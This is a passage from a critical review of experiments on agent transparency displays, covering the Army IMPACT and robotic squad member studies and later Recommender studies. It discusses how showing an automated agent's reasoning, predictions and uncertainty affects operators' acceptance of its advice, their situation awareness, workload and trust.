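| Recommendations accepted out of 8 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have made five correct choices out of eight. Participants with the basic display averaged about 5.5 correct choices, so seeing only the plans gave them little basis for judging the agent.

Adding the reasoning raised correct use by 11 points and correct rejection by 12, so it helped people confirm good plans as well as catch bad ones. In the first convoy experiment, giving a reason had raised only correct rejection, but people there already accepted 93 per cent of the good advice and had little room to improve. In this experiment, people rejected about a quarter of the good plans when they couldn't see the reasoning.

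The full display raised correct rejection by another 14 points over the reasoning display, a significant improvement. Correct use rose by only 2 points, which was not significant. Bhaskara concludes that the uncertainty information led operators to question the agent and reject its advice when it was wrong.

As in the first convoy experiment, correct use did not fall, so participants had not just become more suspicious of the agent. The percentages fit two explanations. The transparent wedges may have shown participants which part of a plan to check against the messages. Or, if the uncertainty markings were more common or more prominent on the bad plans, participants could have treated a heavily marked plan as bad without working out what was wrong with it.

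Participants took about the same time to choose with each display, and their NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ significantly. Objective workload measures showed no increase either. Mercado and colleagues contrasted this with earlier research, in which better performance came with higher workload and slower responses, and concluded that transparency could help "without additional costs". As with the convoy experiments, though, the lack of a significant increase doesn't rule out a moderate one.

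Participants also rated each display on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire of ten statements such as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently". They rated the reasoning and full displays higher than the basic one, but their ratings of the reasoning and full displays did not differ significantly.

### Separating predictions from uncertainty

The second experiment added predictions and uncertainty one at a time, whereas the first had introduced them together. It dropped the basic display and compared a reasoning display, a prediction display that added expected outcomes, and a full display that also added uncertainty. Participants again chose between Plan A and Plan B, and the agent was again wrong three times in eight.

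The researchers also redesigned the screen, replacing the pie chart with sliding bars and moving most of the transparency information from the map to a separate area below it. In a separate test of such graphics, people had found a plan's priorities faster with a bar chart than with a pie chart, and had preferred the bar chart.

Bhaskara quotes the text from one mission, a search for a man. The reasoning display showed how heavily the agent weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. It also described the vehicles, for example that Hawk was the fastest aircraft and that a ground vehicle called Panther could avoid pedestrians. The prediction display added bars showing how well each plan was expected to do on the four factors, and a written prediction that Hawk would arrive first. The full display added that the length of the search was uncertain and that the agent was assuming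 the man would be found quickly.

Predicting that Hawk will arrive first adds very little, since participants who have read that it is the fastest aircraft can already guess this. The bars were probably more useful because they let people compare the plans factor by factor without doing mental arithmetic. If so, the prediction display may have helped mainly by saving people work, rather than by telling them something they couldn't have predicted.

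The uncertainty text expressed doubt and also revealed an assumption the agent had made. If a patrol report has said that the man is hiding, a participant who sees that the agent expects to find him quickly knows what is wrong with the plan and can favour the vehicles that can search for longest. Learning only that the length of the search is uncertain would help less. The full display therefore combined uncertainty with assumptions, and any benefit could have come mostly from the assumptions.

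Correct use and correct rejection were significantly higher with the full display than with the reasoning display. Participants also made significantly better decisions with the prediction display than with the reasoning display. The full display had the highest scores of the three, but the Army group reported significant differences only from the reasoning display, so the small extra gain from adding uncertainty to the predictions is only suggestive. Bhaskara also points out that an early report of the experiment ranked the displays without giving supporting statistics.

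Workload ratings again did not differ significantly, but participants took significantly longer to choose with the full display than with the reasoning display. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that participants spent more time reading and processing the extra information. The longer response times may also account for some of the improvement, since people who spend longer on a choice often choose better. Extra time can't explain the gains in the first experiment, where response times didn't increase.

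It isn't clear why choices were slower only in the second experiment. The new layout may have taken longer to read, because people had to look back and forth between the map and the area below it. The full display also showed more than it had in the first experiment, including predictions for both plans. Because the researchers changed the layout and the content at the same time, comparing the two experiments can't show which change slowed the choices.

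### What the two experiments can be compared on

The reasoning and full displays appear in both experiments. The basic display appears only in the first, and the prediction display only in the second.

| Change in the display | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic to reasoning | Correct use up 11 points, correct rejection up 12 | Not tested |
| Reasoning to prediction | Not tested | Better decisions overall |
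| Prediction to full | Not tested | Highest scores, but no significant gain reported |
| Reasoning to full | Correct rejection up 14 points, no significant change in correct use or decision time | Correct use and correct rejection both up, slower decisions |

Correct rejection rose between the reasoning and full displays in both experiments, despite their different layouts. This is the best-supported result, and it is good evidence that predictions and uncertainty together help people catch an agent's mistakes. The evidence for either one separately is weaker because it comes from comparisons that only the second experiment made.

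The gaps can't be filled by combining the experiments, because their layouts differed and so did the contents of displays with the same name. Gains in the two experiments therefore aren't equivalent, and subtracting the benefit of predictions in the second from the 14-point gain in the first wouldn't show how much displaying uncertainty contributed.

Neither experiment tested a display that showed the plan and its predicted outcomes without the reasoning, a combination the original SAT report had suggested for operators who are short of time. Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested it. Given the slower choices in the second experiment, it would have been a useful fourth condition.

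In a later laboratory study, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that showing an automated aid's confidence had no net effect on people's decisions, which is another reason for caution about displaying uncertainty. The two findings are compatible, because a general confidence rating gives the operator less information than a statement about fog or a search time. The benefit may depend on showing what is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is.

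### Was the higher trust better calibrated?

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe trust in the first experiment as best calibrated with the full display, meaning that correct use and correct rejection were highest. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), a short paper on the interfaces for IMPACT and the robot mule, likewise reports that participants calibrated their trust more appropriately as transparency increased. The claim is true on that definition, but it is based on the same percentages as the improvement in performance, so it is not a separate finding.

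With each display, participants accepted about five recommendations out of eight, and the agent was right five times out of eight, so their overall level of reliance was about right even with the basic display. But they were better at telling good recommendations from bad with the full display, accepting 89 per cent of the good ones and 19 per cent of the bad ones, compared with 76 and 45 per cent with the basic display. This is the temporal specificity that Lee and See described, in which reliance follows the agent's performance from one case to the next.

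The trust ratings are harder to interpret. Participants in the first experiment rated their trust in several of the agent's functions, and the researchers analysed two. Trust in how the agent analysed information did not differ between displays. The researchers had expected this, because the information behind the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. Trust in how the agent suggested and made decisions was significantly higher with the full display than with the basic one.

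The agent made the same proportion of mistakes with every display, so participants who thought its decisions were more accurate with the full display were mistaken. They may instead have rated it higher for showing its uncertainty. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that people can come to trust an unreliable agent more when it shows them where it is uncertain, because they learn that it can identify its own limits. That kind of trust would be reasonable, but asking about the quality of the agent's decisions is a poor way to measure it.

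The trust comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers analysed trust only after the first set of missions, when each participant had used just one display. They were therefore comparing different groups, each with about a third of the sample, and lost the main advantage of having everyone use all three displays.

In the second experiment, the researchers tracked trust across the whole session and adjusted for participants' existing unconscious attitudes to automation. Trust in the agent's analysis was highest with the full display, but trust in its suggestions was highest with the prediction display and fell when the display added uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two such experiments, also reports that transparency raised trust up to a point, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

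This pattern looks better calibrated than the steady rise in the first experiment. The agent analyzed the information it had well, but its suggestions were wrong three times in eight because that information was incomplete. Someone who understood this would have confidence in its analysis but be more cautious about its suggestions. Participants with the full display responded this way, and they also made the best decisions.

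However, participants in the second experiment rated the full display lowest for usability and the prediction display highest. In the convoy experiment, too, users made their best decisions with the display they rated lowest. This may be partly because a display that shows the agent's doubts and assumptions gives users more to check. The wording and layout could also be at fault, and a different way of showing uncertainty might be easier to use. The researchers presented uncertainty in both text and graphics but did not test the two separately.

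### What plan choices reveal about awareness

Neither IMPACT experiment used situation awareness probes. Bhaskara reviewed five studies of transparency displays, including early reports of both experiments. Only one of the five, the robot mule study, measured situation awareness.

The plan choices give some indirect evidence about situation awareness. The agent was wrong only when it lacked information that the participant had been given, so to reject a bad plan for the right reason, the participant had to notice the relevant message and understand how it affected the plan. This is close to what Endsley calls comprehension. Similarly, choosing the faster aircraft because the predictions showed it would arrive in time might involve projection.

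But participants could choose the right plan without understanding why it was right. There were only two plans, so a guess would be correct half the time. Participants correctly rejected 81 per cent of the bad recommendations with the full display and 55 per cent with the basic one. If they guessed whenever they didn't understand, they would have understood only 62 per cent of the bad recommendations with the full display and 10 per cent with the basic one. If they instead accepted the agent's plan whenever they didn't understand, they would have understood 81 and 55 per cent. The gain in understanding could therefore be 52 percentage points or 26, depending on what participants did when they were unsure.

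A person can also understand the situation and still choose the wrong plan. Two operators might know that the commander wants the craft identified, that the boat is faster and that the aircraft has the better camera. If one thinks the craft will escape before the aircraft arrives, that operator may choose the boat. The experimenters would count this as an error even though the operator knew all the relevant facts.

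Questions about the mission would have separated these cases. After a participant chose a plan, the researchers could have blanked the screen and asked which factor the agent had weighted most heavily, which vehicle was low on fuel, or how long Plan B would take. With these freeze probes, a display that showed the whole comparison might even have produced lower scores than the basic one, because participants would have had less reason to remember the details. With real-time probes, participants could have looked up the answers, so the same display might have made them faster.

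Participants could also have chosen the right plan for the unidentified craft while losing track of everything else around the base, and their plan choices would not show it. They were responsible for six vehicles, and reading about two plans in detail could have distracted them from a vehicle that had stopped or strayed from its route. The longer decision times in the second experiment make this more plausible.

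## Autonomous squad member experiments that probed awareness directly

The IMPACT experiments recorded people's choice of plans, which gave only indirect evidence of what they understood. The Army laboratory's experiments with the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule, measured awareness directly by pausing the task and asking questions. Two experiments published in 2015 found no clear improvement with fuller displays. In a later experiment, people understood the robot better and predicted its future state more accurately when the display included the robot's own predictions. None of the three found that fuller displays raised workload.

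### Two early experiments

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched the robot follow a route across a map and had no other task. Each used one of three displays, with 15 students per display.

The status display had four icons, for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Each was green, yellow or red, depending on how much of that resource was left. The reasons display added coloured zones to the map to show what could affect the robot. Red zones marked possible shelling, jammed communications or difficult terrain, and green zones marked helpful areas, such as those where friendly units could provide fire support. The full display added a second set of icons showing the expected state of each resource at the end of the route, and used opacity to show which zones were uncertain.

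If the communications icon turned yellow, a student with the status display would know only that communications had got worse. The reasons display would also show that the robot had just driven through a jammed area.

The students went through six scenarios, each of which stopped several times so they could answer questions from memory. Each of the eight questions came up three times per scenario, so each student answered it 18 times. The table gives the average accuracy.

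| Question | Status | Reasons | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green now? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource should worry the robot least? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| How many times have you stopped for questions? | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| When did the current status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
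| What type of hazard did the robot last cross? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The large differences in the last three rows are not a fair test of awareness, because the status display didn't show the hazard zones. Boyce and colleagues left out the questions in those rows when they compared all three groups, and they dropped the question about the number of stops for statistical reasons. On the remaining four questions, average accuracy was 78 per cent with both the status display and the reasons display, and 76 per cent with the full display.

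The groups differed significantly in a combined test of the four questions (p = .014), but no two displays differed significantly on any single question once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The reasons display and the full display were almost indistinguishable in a separate test on six questions (p = .978).

None of the eight questions was directly about what would happen next, so the experiment could not show whether the predictions helped people project the robot's future state. The students with the full display don't seem to have used the predictions much. When the researchers asked which parts of the display they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 named the current status icons and three named the zones. Nobody named the predicted status icons or the uncertainty markings. Boyce and colleagues think that people with a lot of information relied on the basic information,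 and mention a similar pattern in the laboratory's work on route planning. Students may also have ignored the predictions because no question required them.

Workload ratings averaged 38 out of 100 with the status display, 37 with the reasons display and 41 with the full display. These differences were not significant, nor were those on a shorter rating that students gave during each scenario. But the groups were very small, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the change from the status display to the full one runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 16. Small groups also limited the awareness comparison, since an experiment with three groups of 15 has only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The researchers describe the study as better suited to a pilot.

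*The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic Agent* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015) had a similar outcome. Participants supervised a robot as it crossed simulated urban environments, using a display with one of three levels of information. The additional information neither caused excess workload nor supported situation awareness.

### Four displays and a second task

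The laboratory then user-tested icons for the robot's plans, motivators and predicted outcomes, and grouped them in an "at a glance" module in the corner of the screen. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports an experiment in which 60 people monitored the robot through this kind of display while looking for threats in a virtual environment.

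The experiment compared four versions of the mule's display: a basic display, a reasoning display that added the robot's top motivator, a prediction display, and a full display that also marked uncertainty.

Each participant used all four displays, in varying order. Boyce and colleagues had recommended this change because comparing people with themselves makes small effects easier to detect. The researchers measured awareness of the robot with freeze probes modelled on SAGAT. The results below come from the laboratory's later account, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*.

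| Measure | Significant differences | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | None | Not given |
| Comprehension | Prediction display better than reasoning display | .061 or .066 |
| Projection | Prediction display better than basic and reasoning displays | See below |
| Trust | Prediction display higher than basic and reasoning displays | .097 |
| Workload | None | Not given |

Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in scores that the display accounts for, and by a common rule of thumb .06 is a medium effect. The paper gives both .061 and .066 in its sentence on comprehension and neither in its sentence on projection, so one of them probably belongs to projection. Either way, the display improved scores but accounted for only roughly 6 per cent of the variation, and people's answers depended much more on other things.

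People who could see the robot's predictions were better at projecting its future state, as the SAT model predicts. This is also the least surprising result, because some of the answers may have been on the screen shortly before the questions appeared.

The comprehension result fits the model less well. The reported improvement came when the display added predictions, one step later than the model suggests. Level 2 information is supposed to help people understand why the robot is acting as it is, so comprehension should have improved when the display added the motivator. The motivator may have added little because the basic display already had an icon for the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning. Predictions can also help explain a decision. If the robot's motivator is saving fuel, an operator who also sees a prediction that little fuel will be left will understand why the robot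 is taking the slower route. The experiment didn't test predictions without reasoning, so it can't show whether the two have to appear together.

Perception scores did not differ, which makes sense because all four displays showed the same basic facts. The result is mildly reassuring, since the extra icons could have distracted people from the robot's location or resources.

*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) had already reported the same pattern with four displays. People maintained awareness best, and trusted the robot more, when it gave predictions as well as its actions and reasons. Workload did not differ across the displays. The two papers are similar enough that they may draw on the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

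All of these gains were in awareness of the robot. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues don't compare how many threats people detected with each display, so it is unclear whether people knew more overall or had shifted some attention from the landscape to the robot.

### Why marking uncertainty may not have helped

Adding uncertainty to the prediction display did not improve awareness further. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that the task didn't require this level of detail.

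This is plausible because participants had no decisions to make about the robot. An aura around a possible obstacle is much more useful to an operator who can cancel a detour than to someone who only has to keep track of what the robot is doing. Displays that included uncertainty did help in the IMPACT experiments, where participants had to decide whether to reject the agent's plan.

Questions with one right answer are also a poor way to measure the benefit of showing uncertainty. An operator who knows the robot is unsure whether there is an obstacle ahead understands the situation better than one who takes the obstacle for a fact. But if the experimenter asks what the robot has detected, both would get full marks for answering "an obstacle". A better test would also include questions about how certain the robot was, or what the squad should do if the obstacle turned out not to exist.

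The auras may have made no difference, or they may have cancelled part of the benefit of the predictions. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report advantages over the basic and reasoning displays for the prediction display, but none for the full display. Trust was slightly lower with the full display than with the prediction display, although the difference wasn't significant.

### Higher trust in an equally reliable robot

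Higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated trust, though several of these papers describe it that way. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found that people who received more information reported more trust in the robot, and concluded that such displays are effective for appropriate trust calibration. To test calibration, an experiment has to vary the robot's reliability and check whether trust changes with it.

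The laboratory's other results on trust are mixed. In Boyce and colleagues' technical report, average trust on one questionnaire rose from 57 to 61 over the session with the reasons display and fell by one or two points with the other two displays. These changes differed significantly between the groups (p = .045), but comparisons between individual displays were not significant. On another questionnaire, the change in trust did not differ between the groups.

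*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022), a later report from the laboratory, says that people in the 2016 experiment rated the robot as more human-like when it showed its predictions and uncertainty. They also rated it as more trustworthy, even though its reliability was the same. The added trust is a benefit, but if people trust a robot more because it explains itself, an unreliable robot that explains itself well could gain more trust than it deserves.

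### After the robot makes a mistake

*Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) examined transparency and reliability together. The paper states that nobody had yet examined how transparency affects human performance when the agent is unreliable. This slightly overstates the gap, since RoboLeader and the IMPACT agent gave wrong recommendations about a third of the time. But each agent's reliability was the same with every display, so those experiments couldn't show whether transparency is more or less useful when an agent makes more mistakes.

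The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports, as the main finding, that people lost confidence in a robot after it made a mistake, even when the robot was transparent about its reasoning.

Someone who has watched the robot handle nine events correctly and then fail at the tenth has good reason to lower their estimate of its reliability. A display that kept their confidence unchanged after a real failure would encourage overtrust.

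An explanation could help people judge how far their confidence should fall, and in which of the robot's abilities. If the robot takes cover when there is no danger, and its display shows that it mistook a parked truck for an enemy vehicle, the operator has reason to doubt its sensors but not necessarily its choice of route. If it identified the truck correctly and took cover anyway, the operator has more reason to doubt its planning. Researchers could test whether people make this distinction by comparing mistakes that are likely to recur with mistakes that aren't, and checking whether confidence recovers faster after the second kind when the display explains the mistake.

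This finding is compatible with the convoy and IMPACT results. In those experiments, the agent's reasoning helped people catch a bad recommendation before anyone acted on it, whereas the Army's finding concerns what people think of the robot after it has failed. A display could help prevent mistakes and still do little to restore confidence afterwards.

### A robot that asks questions

The laboratory also studied robots that people could reply to. In a doctoral dissertation, Lakhmani (2019) varied the robot's transparency and the pattern of communication between robot and human. Wright and colleagues (2022) compared two styles of two-way communication and measured awareness and workload.

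In the experiment, a robot searched a building while the participant watched the road outside and reported people and vehicles. When someone entered the area, the robot asked the participant to check whether it had identified the person correctly, for example as a harmless passer-by or as an armed person trying to get in. The participant could confirm this or pick a correction from three options. The exchange ended there in the "directive" style, but in the "nondirective" style the robot then said whether it agreed.

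Fifteen people used the directive style and 17 used the nondirective one. Each person completed one mission with light traffic, in which something new appeared about every ten seconds, and one with heavy traffic, in which something new appeared about every five. The simulation paused six times per mission. The screens went blank, and the participant answered eight multiple-choice questions about the robot and the surroundings.

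A perception question was "What did the robot encounter?", with options such as a weapon cache, an intruder or a roadside bomb. A comprehension question was about the robot's current priority, which was either its own safety or keeping information flowing. A projection question was about the robot's most relevant projected outcome after the latest event, such as being delayed or damaged. The display showed the robot's goal, priority and projected loss in separate places, so people could answer some of these questions by remembering what they had seen there.

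Awareness scores did not differ significantly between the two styles or between light and heavy traffic. Average totals were between 22.8 and 24.6 on 48 questions, but the scoring is unclear. The report's main text describes one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, which would mean people answered about three quarters of the questions correctly. Its appendix mentions only a point for each right answer, which would mean they answered about half correctly.

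A more serious problem with the level-by-level results is that the report gives the same averages and standard deviations for perception as for comprehension in all four conditions, which suggests that someone copied one set over the other. The same table lists 34 participants, although the experiment had 32. Of the three levels, only projection has scores that aren't duplicated. They ranged from 6.1 to 6.9 on 12 questions, with no significant differences.

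Overall workload ratings were also nearly the same, at 53 with the directive style and 52 with the nondirective one. Participants rated the task as more physically demanding with the directive style, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = .057).

In the eye-tracking data, however, blinks averaged 0.47 seconds with the nondirective style and 0.27 seconds with the directive style in heavy traffic, and 0.44 and 0.29 seconds in light traffic (p = .011 for both). Wright and colleagues treat longer blinks as a sign of greater mental workload. They suggest that the robot's replies made people feel more competent, so the extra effort didn't feel like extra work.

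That explanation depends on blink length, which is a doubtful measure. Blinks often shorten when people watch a demanding scene and lengthen when they are drowsy. Blink length also varied about three to four times as much among people with the nondirective style, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference. Pupil size did not differ significantly between the styles.

There is somewhat better evidence that the extra exchange hurt performance. In heavy traffic, people took an average of 6.0 seconds to identify dangerous persons with the nondirective style and 4.0 seconds with the directive style (p = .022). They also identified fewer correctly with the nondirective style (77 per cent compared with 86 per cent), but this difference was not significant. The researchers made dozens of such comparisons with small groups, so the size of the delay is uncertain. But a delay is easy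 to explain, because people had to wait for the robot's reply and read it while traffic kept moving.

This experiment didn't test whether transparency raises awareness, since both groups saw the same information about the robot's goals, priorities and expected losses. Its two-way communication was also more limited than in the Dynamic SAT model, where the human's reply changes the agent's plan. Participants' corrections didn't affect the simulation, so participants couldn't learn that correcting the robot led to better results.

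### Did the extra awareness come free?

The 60-person experiment is the best evidence that a display can raise awareness without raising workload. Its workload result is more informative than the earlier ones because every participant used every display. For example, if one person's ratings of two displays typically differed by 12 points for reasons unrelated to the displays, the average difference between the displays would have a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with about 13 in the experiment by Boyce and colleagues.

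But Selkowitz and colleagues also found more "cognitive processing" with the fuller displays. They list this separately from workload, and researchers usually infer it from eye movements. The fuller displays seem to have given people more to take in without making the task feel harder. This could be harmless, or even a sign that people were using the information. It could also become a problem if the rest of the task demanded more attention, because operators might then have to ignore either the icons or something else.

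The display's format probably kept the added workload low. The laboratory had designed the icons to be read at a glance and had tested them with users, and each new level of transparency added a few symbols to a small part of the screen. By contrast, people made some decisions more slowly with RoboLeader's longer written reasons and with the fullest IMPACT display, which combined text and bars. The squad member results therefore may not hold for an agent whose explanations are written in sentences, even if they convey the same facts. An experiment could test this by showing the same motivators and predictions as icons to one group and as text to another.

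Compact icons also limit how much information a robot can convey. An icon can show that the robot is saving fuel, but not that it estimated its fuel from a faulty gauge or that it hasn't received a new order from the commander. Checking a plan against information the agent lacks, as in the IMPACT experiments, may require more detail than an icon can show, so the operator may have to read more.

The laboratory's own summaries are more positive. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, an overview of the squad member and IMPACT work, describes improvements in operators' task performance as consistent across studies. The results for awareness are less consistent. Two early experiments found no clear benefit, while one later experiment, possibly reported twice, did find a benefit. The later experiment had a better design and probably a better display,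 so it deserves more weight. But because the laboratory changed both the design and the display, it is unclear whether the early displays failed to improve awareness or the early experiments were too small to detect an improvement.

People who monitored the mule also had no recommendation to accept or reject. They could use their better understanding of the robot to answer questions, but not to stop it from making a mistake. For the same reason, these experiments could not detect the slower decisions that appeared in the second IMPACT experiment.

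## Later laboratory tests under time pressure, risk and competing tasks

From about 2020, Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia ran a series of experiments in which people again accepted or rejected an agent's advice. Most used nearly the same task and displays, so they are easier to compare with each other than the Army laboratory's experiments. The group also added conditions that make real decisions harder, such as deadlines, competing tasks and serious consequences for mistakes. Displays with more information usually led people to accept more of the agent's good advice, often in less time and with less effort, but rarely helped them catch bad advice.

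### The shared task

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes the task in detail. The participant, usually a student, sees a map with a search area and two uninhabited vehicles, and must choose the better one for the mission. Three numbers beside each vehicle give the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it will use. Lower is better for all three. A separate window shows how much each number matters for this mission, such as 80 per cent for time and 10 per cent for each of the others.

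Symbols on the map show conditions such as rain and how much each adds to or subtracts from a vehicle's number. A condition counts only if it lies on the vehicle's path. An agent called the Recommender does the same sums as the participant and proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. It sometimes omits a condition or uses the wrong amount. After each mission, participants learn whether the Recommender was right and whether they were.

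The low-transparency display shows only how heavily the Recommender weighted the three numbers, which is roughly Level 1 information. The high-transparency display also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each number. A bar graph next to these labels shows which conditions the Recommender took into account, how much it added or subtracted for each, and the resulting score. The group counts this as Levels 1 to 3, because the scores are projections of how each vehicle would perform. Some experiments also used a medium display, which shows the final scores but not how the Recommender reached them.

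Suppose an aircraft needs 12 minutes and a ground vehicle needs 15, but a storm on the aircraft's path adds 6 minutes. Time has a weight of 80 per cent, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. The Recommender does not account for the storm and proposes the aircraft. With the low-transparency display, the participant has to find the storm on the map and add the delay. With the high-transparency display, the aircraft's bar shows 12 minutes with no storm symbol above it, and a green outline marks it as the faster vehicle. A participant who compares the graph with the map will notice that the symbol is missing, but the graph alone supports choosing the wrong vehicle.

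In the Army's multi-vehicle experiments, the agent made mistakes because it hadn't received a message that the participant had. Here, the agent has all the facts but makes a calculation error. The fuller display shows the agent's calculation, which saves the participant a lot of arithmetic when it is correct, but the participant still has to redo part of it to detect an error.

### More good advice accepted, but no more bad advice caught

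In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 131 participants each completed 100 missions with the low-transparency display and 100 with the high-transparency one. The Recommender was right three times in four. With the high-transparency display, correct use rose from 86 to 91 per cent, but correct rejection rose only from 72 to 73 per cent. (One of the paper's tables swaps the two correct-use figures.) Together, these changes mean about four more correct choices per 100 missions, or 86.5 instead of 82.5.

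Participants had chosen correctly 83 per cent of the time during practice, without the Recommender. The agent with the low-transparency display therefore seems to have added little to what participants could do alone, although they had completed only 20 missions by then and probably improved later.

The group summarises such results with two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well people distinguish good advice from bad. The criterion, c, is how far they lean towards agreeing or disagreeing regardless of the advice. Both use z, which converts a percentage into a distance on the normal curve:

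d′ = z(correct use) + z(correct rejection)

c = ½ [z(correct rejection) − z(correct use)]

For the high-transparency display, z is 1.34 for 91 per cent and 0.61 for 73 per cent, so d′ is 1.95 and c is about −0.36. A negative c means a bias towards agreeing. The published figures differ slightly because Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft calculated d′ and c for each person and then averaged them. They found that d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15 with the high-transparency display and c fell from −0.25 to −0.39.

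The formula for c gives a more negative value whenever people accept more good advice while rejecting the same share of bad advice, as participants did in this experiment. The researchers describe the change in c as an increased bias towards agreeing, and warn designers that transparency may lead people to rely too much on incorrect advice, although these participants didn't accept more of it.

Some bias towards agreeing is also sensible when the agent is right three times in four. By the usual model, someone with a d′ of 2 would make the most correct choices with a c of about −0.55, which is further towards agreement than participants went with either display. The best c would be different if accepting a bad plan did much more harm than rejecting a good one, as it might in a military operation.

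The warning has better support from an experiment that Bhaskara and colleagues published in 2021, in which people did over-rely on the agent. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, participants rejected bad advice less often when transparency increased, and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

Fuller displays helped people catch mistakes in the Army's multi-vehicle experiments but not in these, and the reason is not obvious. One likely reason is that the mistakes were of different types. A participant who has just read that the commander's priorities have changed can see at a glance that the agent is still favouring speed, whereas noticing that a bar is 4 minutes too short takes a deliberate check. The Recommender was also right more often than the Army's agent, so participants had less reason to check its advice. Even with the simplest display, they rejected 72 per cent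 of its bad advice, compared with 55 per cent in the Army's first experiment, so there was less room for improvement.

In a later study by the same group, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2025), some participants received feedback when their trust in the Recommender was inappropriate. The feedback told them to take their time and look carefully at the display, but it did not make their choices more accurate. The more transparent display improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust.

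### Deadlines and competing tasks

Time pressure might make a fuller display more useful, because it saves people calculation, or less useful, because they have no time to read it. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, compared missions of 25 seconds with missions of 12 seconds. In the confidence experiment, where people had up to 25 seconds, correct decisions took 11 or 12 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit would have been too short for many of them.

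Accuracy fell and rated workload rose under the shorter deadline. Higher transparency improved accuracy, trust and usability ratings, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. It also did not change workload ratings, according to the group's later summary. As in the confidence experiment, the gain in accuracy came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice.

Transparency can still help hurried operators even if it "did not mitigate" time pressure. For example, a fuller display might raise accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent when operators have plenty of time, and from 72 to 77 per cent when they are in a hurry. The fuller display adds 5 points in both cases, and the deadline lowers accuracy by 8 points with either display. Someone choosing a display for hurried operators would still want the fuller one, but shouldn't expect it to make up for the lost time.

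The group found much the same in an experiment with competing tasks (Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, 2023), where some participants had other work to do without the agent's help. By the group's later accounts, higher transparency again improved accuracy, mainly by raising correct use, but did not offset the decline in performance caused by the extra work. It made no difference to decision times, workload ratings or trust. These results are less favourable than those of the confidence experiment, where the fuller display improved all three measures, but they don't show that the additional information burdened busy participants.

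### When mistakes cost more

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, used financial incentives to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the Recommender's advice with a calculator, so the researchers could count these checks rather than infer them from decision times.

On high-risk missions, people used the calculator more, rejected more of the bad advice and reported higher workload. This is some of the clearest evidence in the series that people can catch more of the agent's mistakes, and it came from raising the risk rather than changing the display. Higher transparency did not make decisions more accurate or affect workload, but people with higher transparency checked the advice less often. Only people with less transparency took longer over high-risk decisions.

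Less checking could reflect complacency, or it could reflect efficiency, since people have less need to redo sums on a calculator when the display already shows them. Complacency should have led people to accept more bad advice, and the researchers reported no such harm from transparency, so efficiency seems the more likely explanation. Still, relying on the agent's own working instead of an independent check is a risk if that working is wrong.

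The effect of risk did not reappear in a later experiment by the group. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) labelled each mission as low or high risk and told 73 students that mistakes on high-risk missions would cost them more of a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. The labels had no significant effect on accuracy or decision time. The students may not have cared much about the difference, because a few dollars is a poor substitute for the risk of losing a vehicle or a life.

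### Less reliable agents

People tend to reject too much good advice from an agent that is often wrong, and to accept too much bad advice from one that is nearly always right. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether a more transparent display reduces either problem. They divided 193 people into four groups. Each group used either the medium- or the high-transparency display, with a Recommender that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable. Reliability stayed the same throughout a session, so the experiment did not test whether people notice when it changes.

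People rejected good advice less often with the high-transparency display, where correct use was 94 per cent overall, compared with 88 per cent with the medium display. Correct use was significantly lower for the less reliable agent with the medium display, but reliability made no significant difference with the high-transparency one. People using the high-transparency display also decided faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0, and rated their workload lower, at 53 out of 100 instead of 58.

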